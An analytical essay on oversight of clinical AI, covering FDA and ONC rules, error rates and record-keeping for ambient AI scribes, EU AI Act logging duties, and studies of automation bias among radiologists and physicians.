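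Radiology has a similar pair of examples. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis can qualify for enforcement discretion, but one that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient to recommend whether to start a drug is a device. Neither program analyses the scan itself, so the first criterion does not distinguish them.

### The case for the exemption and the case against it

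Supporters of the exemption can point out that doctors already consult textbooks, guidelines and drug labels without the FDA approving each use, and that much exempt software does the same job faster. The FDA's examples include warnings about drug interactions and reminders for cancer screening. If each of these needed clearance, useful tools could reach patients later and developers might hesitate to update them. According to Medmarc, Senator Bill Cassidy criticised even the 2022 guidance in April 2024 for departing from the Cures Act, which had given developers more freedom.

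Another argument, based on professional responsibility, is that the law should give doctors the information they need and leave the decision to them, since they are licensed and trained and know facts about the patient that the software lacks. The fourth criterion supports this by giving developers who want the exemption a reason to explain products they might otherwise keep opaque.

The main objection is that disclosure does not lead clinicians to review the recommendation. The students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions that they could have caught by looking at another instrument, and checking a recommendation against several clinical studies takes far more effort. Like Article 14, the fourth criterion covers what the reviewer can know but not her fatigue or her department's incentives. A developer can meet the criterion whether or not explanations help clinicians catch errors,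 which is a question for experiments.

The objection carries more weight because the possibility of review by a clinician replaces another safeguard. The FDA examines devices that need clearance before they are sold, and clinicians can still catch errors afterwards. Exempt software doesn't get that examination, so the clinician using it may be the only independent check on its recommendations.

The case for the exemption is weaker when review takes more effort. A doctor can check an allergy warning in seconds by looking at the patient's allergy list. To check a ranking of cancer drugs, she may have to read several trials and decide how well each one applies. The exemption makes good sense for the warning, but for the ranking it relies on work that a busy doctor may well skip. Complete documentation is weak evidence that she does that work.

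### Disclosure rules for predictive tools in health records

Separate federal rules required disclosure whether or not a tool was a device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified records to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having them, according to survey data in The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

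ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule in late 2023. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. Developers had to disclose 31 "source attributes" describing how each tool was built, validated and maintained. These include intended use, out-of-scope use, and descriptions of the training and test data (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). By 31 December 2024, the software had to give users access to a plain-language version. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label.

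The rule defined predictive tools broadly, as technology that uses relationships learned from training data to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the information was meant to help users judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid and effective. But Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the duty applied only to tools a developer supplied as part of certified health IT. A hospital that bought a separate prediction tool from another company could not count on receiving a model card.

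A model card also describes the tool in general. A doctor can learn from it that the developer tested a risk score mainly on older patients, but not that the score in front of her used an outdated blood pressure reading. The FDA's recommendation on missing and unexpected inputs is closer to what she needs for that patient.

These requirements remain in force only until 28 December 2026. On 28 October, ONC published a rule, HTI-5, that removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and reduced that to 14 after many objections, but it kept the plan to abolish model cards. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged.

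One of ONC's reasons was that model cards had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. This resembles the objection to the fourth criterion, since information that nobody uses does not protect patients. But the lack of evidence could equally have been a reason to test whether clinicians used the cards and to improve them. Removing the cards makes review harder for clinicians who want to do it and for the hospital staff who choose which tools to buy.

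Developers of predictive tools will still have some duties. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check their obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law. A developer that relies on the fourth criterion will still have a reason to disclose much of the same information, because otherwise the FDA could treat its product as a device. Hospitals that want more information will have to negotiate for it, and The Legal 500 suggests that they review their licence and service agreements.

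## Whether the reviewer can reconstruct what the system produced

Reconstructing an AI output means establishing what the system received, what it produced, what the reviewer saw and what the reviewer changed. During the review, a doctor who cannot trace a sentence in the output to its source has no good way to tell whether it is right. If the sentence turns out months later to be wrong, the hospital may have no record of what was on her screen. Without that record, nobody can tell whether she overlooked the error or never had a fair chance to see it.

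Ambient scribes are prone to both failures. A radiologist can go back to the CT scan, but the source of a scribe's note is a conversation, and the hospital may delete the recording once the doctor has signed the note.

### How an allergy disappears

In this invented case, a patient tells her doctor that she once had a rash after taking amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The scribe's draft lists "no known allergies". The doctor corrects a date elsewhere in the draft, misses the allergy line and signs. The software then overwrites the draft with the signed version and deletes the audio. Eight months later, another doctor reads the note and prescribes amoxicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. The hospital tries to find out what went wrong.

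The scribe's input was the sound that reached the microphone. If the patient mentioned the rash while a printer was running, the scribe may never have received the words. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) distinguishes between details the model dropped from a note and details the recording never contained. The hospital would need the audio to know which happened.

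The raw output has two parts because scribes commonly transcribe the recording and then use a large language model to write the note from the transcript. If the transcript contains the word "amoxicillin", the error arose in the second step. The supplier would need to know which step caused the error to fix the product. Even if the hospital had the audio, running the software again would not establish what it originally wrote, because a language model can write a different draft from the same conversation and the supplier may have updated the model since.

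The doctor may also have seen something different from what the model wrote. The screen might have put the allergy line under a collapsed heading or marked it as uncertain. Without a copy of the display, the hospital cannot tell whether she missed a clearly visible statement or would have had to expand a heading to see it.

An edit history would show that the scribe wrote "no known allergies" and that the doctor left the words unchanged. Without one, the record doesn't show which of them wrote the words.

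Only the signed version survives, with a false statement above the doctor's name. All the remaining evidence points to her, even if the microphone, the model or the screen layout caused the error. She is an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

A similar error occurred in the simulated medication histories used in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*. The scribe, which analysed video as well as sound, got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, including a prawn allergy that it recorded as "nil known". The researchers could identify the error because they had a human-written reference for every recording.

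### How often scribes get notes wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched each note for errors in twelve separate passes, and two models from different companies then tried to refute the more important of these suspected errors. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. The largest group concerned allergies and medication, with 111 findings that probably represent about 47 distinct errors. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

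The consultations were recordings and scripts, not live appointments, and the scribes had no access to a patient record. Some of the errors were invented names and dates that a record might have prevented. Excluding those errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The figure also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction to the reviewing model with a lenient one, the share of candidate errors that it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians checked samples of the findings and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. But they also judged that all 13 candidates in their samples that the models had rejected were genuine errors. Either the strict standard was too strict, or clinicians tend to agree with flags they are asked to check. The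 study cannot separate these explanations.

Rates per sentence look much lower. According to Fox and colleagues, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors examine 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. The doctors found hallucinations (fabricated content) in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. The two rates are not directly comparable because the first is a share of what the model wrote and the second is a share of what people said. Even at 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors were independent. The researchers had links to a vendor, which is another reason for caution.

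It is unclear what share of errors are omissions. Earlier audits by human reviewers put it between 54% and 86%, whereas Fox and colleagues found 23.1%. The results are much closer when researchers measure the share of notes that contain an omission. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians assessed drafts from their own clinics and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The 18% could be too low, because physicians who rate their own drafts may miss whatever they have forgotten.

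The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province chose AI scribes for its doctors. Its procurement agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Of the 20 scribes that the agency approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine fabricated information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, with no minimum.

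The audit used only two recordings, and JMIR reports that physicians objected to it. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. On the other hand, the vendors produced their notes offline. They had to attest that the notes were unedited, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

None of this shows how many errors reach the patient's record, because a doctor may correct them first. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors clinicians catch before signing.

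### Tracing a sentence to its source

The doctor in the invented case can catch the false allergy line only if she remembers what the patient said or looks it up. Source linking is meant to make looking it up quick by connecting each sentence of the note to the transcript passage it came from. If she clicked on "no known allergies", she would see the patient's answer about allergies or find that no passage supports the sentence.

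This helps with statements that are in the note. If the draft had left out allergies, the doctor would have no sentence to click and would have to compare the whole conversation with the note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* points out that this comparison brings back part of the work scribes are supposed to remove. One geriatrician told JMIR that his scribe gets him home 30 minutes earlier. He would lose much of that time if he had to read every transcript.

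Software could do some of the checking. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. That test also covered only what the summaries contained, so it didn't measure whether the checker could find what a note leaves out.

A link's usefulness also depends on the quality of the transcript it leads to. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all of them. Transcripts from four of the products often repeated or dropped words, which made them harder to consult quickly.

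If the patient speaks through an interpreter, an error in the note may have started with the interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into their notes. Of the ten errors in interpreting what the patient said, one scribe passed on eight and the other all ten. A doctor who follows the link from such a note finds the interpreter's mistaken English, which matches the note. To catch the error, she would need the original audio and someone who understands the patient's language.

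A reviewer may not use an accurate source, or may misread it, and doctors have missed errors in drafted patient messages. Linking to sources removes one obstacle to proper review, but only an experiment with deliberately inserted errors can show how many more errors doctors catch with the links.

### Deleting the recording

In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's transcription model, Whisper, sometimes invented text, and that Nabla, a company that used it for medical notes, deleted the original audio. Products have changed since then, but the 2026 audit still found invented content in finished notes. Official guidance in England now explicitly allows hospitals to delete the audio.

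NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the clinician responsible for the note's accuracy. She must check every note within a timeframe that allows "a meaningful review" and correct any errors before the note enters the record. Once she has signed it off as accurate and adequate, the organisation may delete both the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The guidance suggests telling patients at the start of the appointment that the recording will be deleted after the check.

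There is a good privacy reason to delete the recording once the doctor signs the note, since the recording contains far more than the note needs. But the software deletes it even if the doctor signed the note without reading it, which is when the hospital most needs the recording to check what the software wrote.

Patients' data protection rights help only in part. A patient can ask for a copy of the recording and the transcript, and NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion when they receive such a request. But she has to ask before they are deleted, when she probably doesn't know that the note is wrong. She can still have the note corrected later, but if the hospital disputes her account, neither side can show what she said.

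NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* comes closer to what an investigator would need. It suggests that organisations buying a scribe ask how long the product keeps the audio, transcripts, user interactions and final outputs, and whether the clinician can look at the transcript after the software has written the note, but it sets no minimum acceptable answers. It also recommends that organisations collect and analyse their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer.

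A hospital that deleted every recording probably couldn't do this well, because it would have to rely on clinicians to report errors in their own notes, as the clinic study *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* did. Keeping a random sample of recordings for a few months would allow an independent check and fits the exception for monitoring. It would not help the patient in the invented case unless the sample included her consultation.

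### What the AI Act requires organisations to log

Under Article 12 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 12*), high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system's operation.

The article does not list those events for most systems, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider could argue that it only needs to log that the system produced a draft at 10:14 and a user signed it at 10:16. Such a log would help find crashes or unusual patterns of use, but it would not contain any of the draft's text.

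Article 12(3) is more precise, but it applies only to remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5). The Act does not require this of other high-risk systems, so the CT tool's log need not name the radiologist who accepted a flag. Even the biometric logs need not record what the people verifying a result saw or how long they looked.

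Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control, so if the scribe runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital may hold very few of them.

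The patient in the invented case had her reaction after eight months, so a hospital that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would already have deleted them. Someone could object that six months is not "appropriate" for a note that doctors may consult for decades. But datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, and some organisations will probably treat it as the norm.

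According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty will apply from the same dates as Article 14, and it is equally unclear whether the duty will cover scribes. NHS England thinks a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation would probably be a medical device under UK rules, but this does not settle the question in the EU.

### A record of the decision

To be able to reconstruct a review, a hospital therefore has to keep more than the Act clearly requires. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Thokozile Phiri asks whether an organisation could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw, how confident the system appeared, which model version produced the recommendation and whether the clinician could still intervene. Another user,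 Royce Priem, replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision and that later documentation cannot recover them. The posts are personal opinions with no official standing, but Priem's distinction is useful for deciding what to capture.

| Field | What it would tell the hospital in the amoxicillin case | When to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether other notes may contain the same fault | Live, unless the supplier keeps a dated history of releases |
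| Inputs | Whether the mention of the rash reached the scribe | Live |
| Raw output | Whether the scribe wrote "no known allergies" | Live, because a second run may produce a different draft |
| Output as displayed | Whether the allergy line was visible | Live |
| Confidence shown | Whether the screen marked the line as uncertain | Live |
| Time open | Whether the doctor could have read the whole draft | Live |
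| Edits | Who wrote the line and what the doctor changed | Live |
| Reversibility | Whether she could still stop the note from reaching other systems | Live |
| Reviewer's training and authority | Whether she was in a position to correct the draft | Later, from staff records |

The hospital can also recover some facts about the patient later. She can describe the rash again, an older record may mention it, and a test may confirm the allergy. This would show that the note was wrong, but not how the error happened.

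Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier for any of the three scribes, although model version looks like the easiest field to fill in. They could only date the scribes' notes. A hospital in the same position would not know whether an error came from the current model or one the supplier had already replaced. The hospital could make the identifier a condition of the contract.

To show whether an action can be reversed, the record also has to cover the connected systems. As with the CT tool's alert to the surgeons, the doctor may be unable to withdraw a prescription request that the scribe sent to the pharmacy before she signed.

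IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that a deployer should be able to produce records that name the reviewer and set out her authority to decide, the events that should make her intervene and the route for escalating a problem. It adds that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. A hospital can write most of these details down in advance, as long as it keeps the old versions of its policies.

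Another contributor to the forum, Mototsugu Shiraki, also suggests recording clinicians' reasons when they make a decision, because people can adjust their reasons once they know the outcome. That is true, but writing reasons down takes time, so software that requires them only when clinicians reject an output gives them an incentive to accept it.

### The costs of keeping it

Recordings of consultations are among the most sensitive data a hospital holds. The Ontario audit describes a hospital where an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Keeping first drafts is a less obvious risk, because they can contain details that clinicians later delete. NHS England tells clinicians to remove information about third parties that the record does not need, such as a remark about a patient's brother.

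Audio accounts for most of the storage cost, since drafts and edit histories are text and take up little space. NHS England advises organisations to agree in advance who will pay for storage and for answering patients' requests for their data. These costs are a reason to keep audio for less time than text. A hospital could keep the draft, the edits and the model version for as long as the note, with restricted access, and delete most of the audio after a short fixed period that does not depend on when the doctor signs the note. Once a recording was deleted, the hospital could no longer check the note against the conversation, but it would still know what the scribe wrote and what the doctor changed.

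Keeping the draft can hurt or help the hospital in a liability claim. A stored draft that plainly shows the false allergy line would be evidence against the doctor, so a hospital might prefer not to have it. But NHS England warns that NHS organisations may be liable for claims arising from AI products in any case, and recommends contracts that set out the supplier's share of responsibility. Without the draft, the hospital would struggle to show that the supplier's product introduced the error.

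The record also shows how staff work, so a manager could use it to rank doctors by how fast they sign, or to compare their override rates, which are hard to interpret on their own. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it does not limit what employers may do with the logs. Doctors who know that the software times them may leave notes open for longer without reading them more closely. Keeping a record might even change the review itself, a possibility researchers have tested by telling radiologists that AI results would be kept or deleted. A hospital can reduce the pressure on doctors by opening individual records only when it investigates an incident and using grouped data for everything else.

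Time open is perhaps the most intrusive field, and it is useful mainly for showing that a note was not read. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word note takes two minutes to read, so a doctor who signed it after four seconds did not read it. If she had it open for three minutes, she may have read every line or been on the phone. The corrected date in the invented case shows that the doctor looked at that part of the draft, but not whether she considered the allergy line. Even a complete record cannot show that the reviewer thought about what she approved.

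Ontario did not require doctors to attest that they had verified their notes, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario recommended that the software enforce such an attestation. This might remind some doctors to check. But a doctor who signs notes without reading them can attest just as quickly, so the hospital would have an extra record that doesn't show whether she read them.

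## How a wrong AI suggestion changes clinicians' decisions

An AI suggestion can change a reviewer's decision even when the reviewer has the images, the patient's record and enough time to read both. To measure this, researchers need to know what clinicians would have decided without the suggestion. Suppose the CT tool flags a harmless calcification as blood and 40% of radiologists accept the flag. If 35% would have mistaken it for blood anyway, the flag misled very few of them, but if only 5% would have, it misled many. Some of the best-known experiments lack this comparison, which limits what they can show.

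### Wrong advice on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but was simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

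Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience but included only five radiologists.

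These falls are too large to dismiss, but they probably combine a gain from correct advice with a loss from wrong advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, correct advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. Nobody read the mammograms without advice, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 60-point gap was harm from wrong advice. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, although the category helps doctors decide what to do next.

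AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham pilot study, published in July 2026, in which ten readers interpreted mammograms on their own and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 normal mammograms that it wrongly marked. Of the 14 cancers the tool missed, readers found a median of 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

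On the normal mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity, the share they correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39% when they used the tool. The tool marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so some marks had low scores. In one normal mammogram, it marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked this mammogram on their own, but only two did so with the tool. The low scores may have reassured them, just as the absence of any mark may have reassured them about the missed cancers.

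The readers may have become less willing to recall patients by the second round, which could explain part of the result. They all did the unaided round first, and they recalled fewer patients in both groups of cases in the second. Such a shift would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the tool had no influence. Signal detection measures can help separate a change in willingness to recall from a change in the ability to recognise cancer. Still, a 32-point fall in sensitivity is a serious warning about errors of omission. Training on automation bias failed to reduce such errors in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

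### Automation bias or bad information

Radiologists often have only seconds for each image and may know little about how the AI works. Physicians with AI training and more time might resist wrong advice better. Qazi and colleagues tested such a group in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, an average of 12.5 minutes each.

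All of the physicians could choose whether to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group used them.

Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors in the flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors was about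 28 points.

The trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping physicians rather than flawed advice misleading them. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a tool it had tested. The trial gives good reason to doubt that training alone protects physicians, but it cannot show how much difference the training made, because every participant was trained.

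Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result resembles the ordinary effect of bad information. A physician will also make worse diagnoses after a mislabelled blood test or a colleague's mistaken opinion, and nobody would call that automation bias.

Adding a group without AI would answer only part of this objection, because it would show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, but not whether physicians are more likely to follow flawed advice when it comes from AI. To test that, researchers would have to give physicians the same wrong recommendation, in the same words, and tell some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a colleague. If physicians followed it more often when told it came from ChatGPT, that would be evidence of a bias towards automated advice, while equal rates would mean the AI label had added nothing.

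Automation bias means relying *too much* on an output, so an error after wrong advice is not enough to prove it. A doctor who is unsure and knows that a tool is right 95% of the time may be sensible to follow it, even though she will sometimes be wrong as a result. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them some reason to trust the next one.

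Whether the doctor was biased or reasonably misled makes little difference to the patient, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust machines too readily, training about AI might help, whereas if they fail to check plausible information from any source, hospitals need to make checking easier. The distinction also matters under the EU's AI Act, since a provider accused of neglecting automation bias could argue that its users had only received bad information.

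Experiments with a baseline support the claim that wrong AI advice can be worse than none. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points when they were given predictions from systematically biased AI models. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that wrong recommendations also pushed accuracy well below the baseline in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Neither result shows whether the same advice from a person would have reduced accuracy as much.

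### Errors left in drafted messages

In these experiments, clinicians were given AI advice while making a diagnosis. When an AI drafts a document, the reviewer instead has to find any mistakes in text that is otherwise ready to send. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this task with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians removed those errors before sending the replies.

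In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty AI-generated drafts. Only one physician dealt with all four faulty drafts. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with the error in each faulty draft. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without editing it, so at least four per draft must have edited the text but left the error in place. The doctor in the invented amoxicillin case did the same, correcting a date but missing the false allergy line. A hospital that counted every edited draft as a successful review would have missed these failures.

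Physicians in the study were not asked to write replies from scratch, so it cannot show whether the drafts caused more errors than physicians would have made on their own. This matters less here than in a study of diagnosis, because oversight depends on whether reviewers stop wrong drafts, and most reviewers in this simulation did not. The exact percentage is uncertain because the study included only 20 physicians and four errors. Other kinds of error might be easier or harder to spot.

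### When most of the advice is right

A study with many wrong suggestions can measure harm, but it is weak evidence of whether a tool helps overall. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, used a real model that made its own mistakes. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 MRI scans of the knee for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician read every scan once with the tool and once without it, at least 14 days apart. The order of the two readings was random.

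The tool raised clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings with it. Wang and colleagues attributed 132 of these errors (45.5%) to automation bias. They counted an error as automation bias if the clinician was right without the tool and the tool was wrong.

The full set of outcomes puts that figure in perspective. The percentages are shares of all 8,000 readings.

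| Clinician without the tool, then with it | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 79.9% | 5.3% |
| Right, then wrong | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The tool was wrong in 9.1% of readings. In those readings, clinicians were right about 77% of the time on their own and 67% of the time with the tool. When the tool was right, their accuracy rose from about 88% to 99%. Across all readings, correct advice added about ten percentage points to accuracy and wrong advice subtracted about one.

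The 45.5% figure is high partly because the tool removed so many other errors. Clinicians made about 1,020 errors without it and 290 with it, so the errors it may have caused are a large share of a much smaller total.

Some of the 132 errors may not be due to the tool. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians changed from a wrong answer to the right one even though the tool's diagnosis was wrong. They presumably changed their minds for reasons other than the tool's diagnosis, as people do when they repeat a difficult task. Some of the changes from right to wrong probably have the same cause. Subtracting the 0.8% from the 1.7% leaves 0.9%, or about a quarter of the errors instead of nearly half. This correction is rough because clinicians may change their minds more often in one direction than the other.

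Review also raised the share of correct readings from 90.9% for the tool alone to 96.4% for clinicians using it. The clinicians gave the right answer in about two thirds of the readings where the tool was wrong and overrode fewer than 1% of its correct results. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy, and it is a much better result than the one from the drafted messages.

The same may not happen in a busy clinic, because the clinicians in the study looked for one injury in one ligament and no patient depended on their answers. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company, and three shared a patent on the model.

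Wang and colleagues also interviewed 20 of the clinicians. All of them denied that the tool had misled them, and one called its mistakes "obvious". A hospital therefore cannot rely on its staff to report how often a tool misleads them.

Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the tool's diagnosis when its output fell in a range where it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. This would have affected 16 of the 200 scans. To estimate the effect, they replaced the clinicians' answers on those scans with the ones given without the tool. Misleading events fell from 132 to 77, but total errors fell only from 290 to 265, partly because clinicians also lost some useful advice. They chose and tested the range on the same readings, so the benefit might be smaller on new scans.

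### Why reviewers follow wrong suggestions

One possible mechanism is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own judgement towards it. A radiologist who sees "haemorrhage suspected" before she opens the scan may look for blood and mistake an ambiguous white spot for it, even if she examines the image carefully.

Anchoring could explain why unreliable suggestions influenced clinicians in the knee study. The tool displayed a confidence level with each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned clinicians not to depend on the tool when that level was low. But clinicians were misled more often than corrected in a range where the displayed confidence was only 25%. The low figure should have weakened their trust, but the suggestion may still have influenced where they started their own reasoning. This explanation is uncertain because the tool's confidence was probably lowest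 on the hardest scans, where clinicians would also have been least sure of their own answers.

If anchoring is the main cause, reviewers should do better when they judge the case before they see the AI's suggestion. Liu and colleagues describe a supervision method called DEFT-AI, in which trainees must state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation. This would help less with a reviewer who is trying to save effort, because she could write down a hasty guess and then accept the recommendation anyway.

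Clinicians may also follow wrong suggestions because it saves effort. In the knee study, they spent an average of 14.0 seconds on a scan without the tool and 9.4 seconds with it. General orthopaedic doctors, whom the tool misled most often, cut their time from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds. The sports medicine experts, whom it misled least, barely changed theirs, from 8.8 to 8.4 seconds. But less time does not always mean a worse review, since the general orthopaedic doctors' accuracy rose from 79.0% to 95.5% even as they worked faster.

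The Nottingham study measured effort more directly by tracking readers' eyes. On cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) per second with the tool, compared with 0.47 without it. The average fixation also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. These changes are consistent with a less thorough search, but they are small next to the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and decided not to recall the patient because the tool had not marked them. In that case, telling readers to look for longer would not solve the problem.

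A third mechanism is trust built by correct outputs. After sixty correct flags, a radiologist has good evidence that the sixty-first is probably correct too, and she may stop checking. Dratsch and colleagues built this trust by making the first ten suggestions correct. Their radiologists also read faster as the experiment went on, although practice alone could explain that. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would need a second group that saw some wrong suggestions at the start.

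Learned trust does not fully explain why people follow wrong advice. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's accuracy but still followed many of its wrong instructions. Clinicians in the knee study had seen examples of the tool's mistakes before they began. There is probably more than one cause, and the experiments do not establish which matters most. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, tested whether a prompt at the moment of decision could help.

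### Experience, difficulty and the frequency of errors

Experience offers some protection, but the kind of experience seems to matter more than the number of years. The general orthopaedic doctors in the knee study had five to ten years of experience in their field, while the sports medicine trainees had one to three. The tool misled the general doctors an average of 4.5 times each, the trainees 3.1 times, and the sports medicine experts, who regularly diagnose this injury, 1.6 times. A hospital that assigns a senior doctor to check an AI output outside her specialty may therefore get less protection than it expects.

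The doctors with the least relevant experience also gained the most from the tool. It corrected the general orthopaedic doctors an average of 36.1 times each, compared with 4.4 times for the experts. On this evidence, withdrawing the tool from the general orthopaedic doctors because it sometimes misled them would leave their patients worse off.

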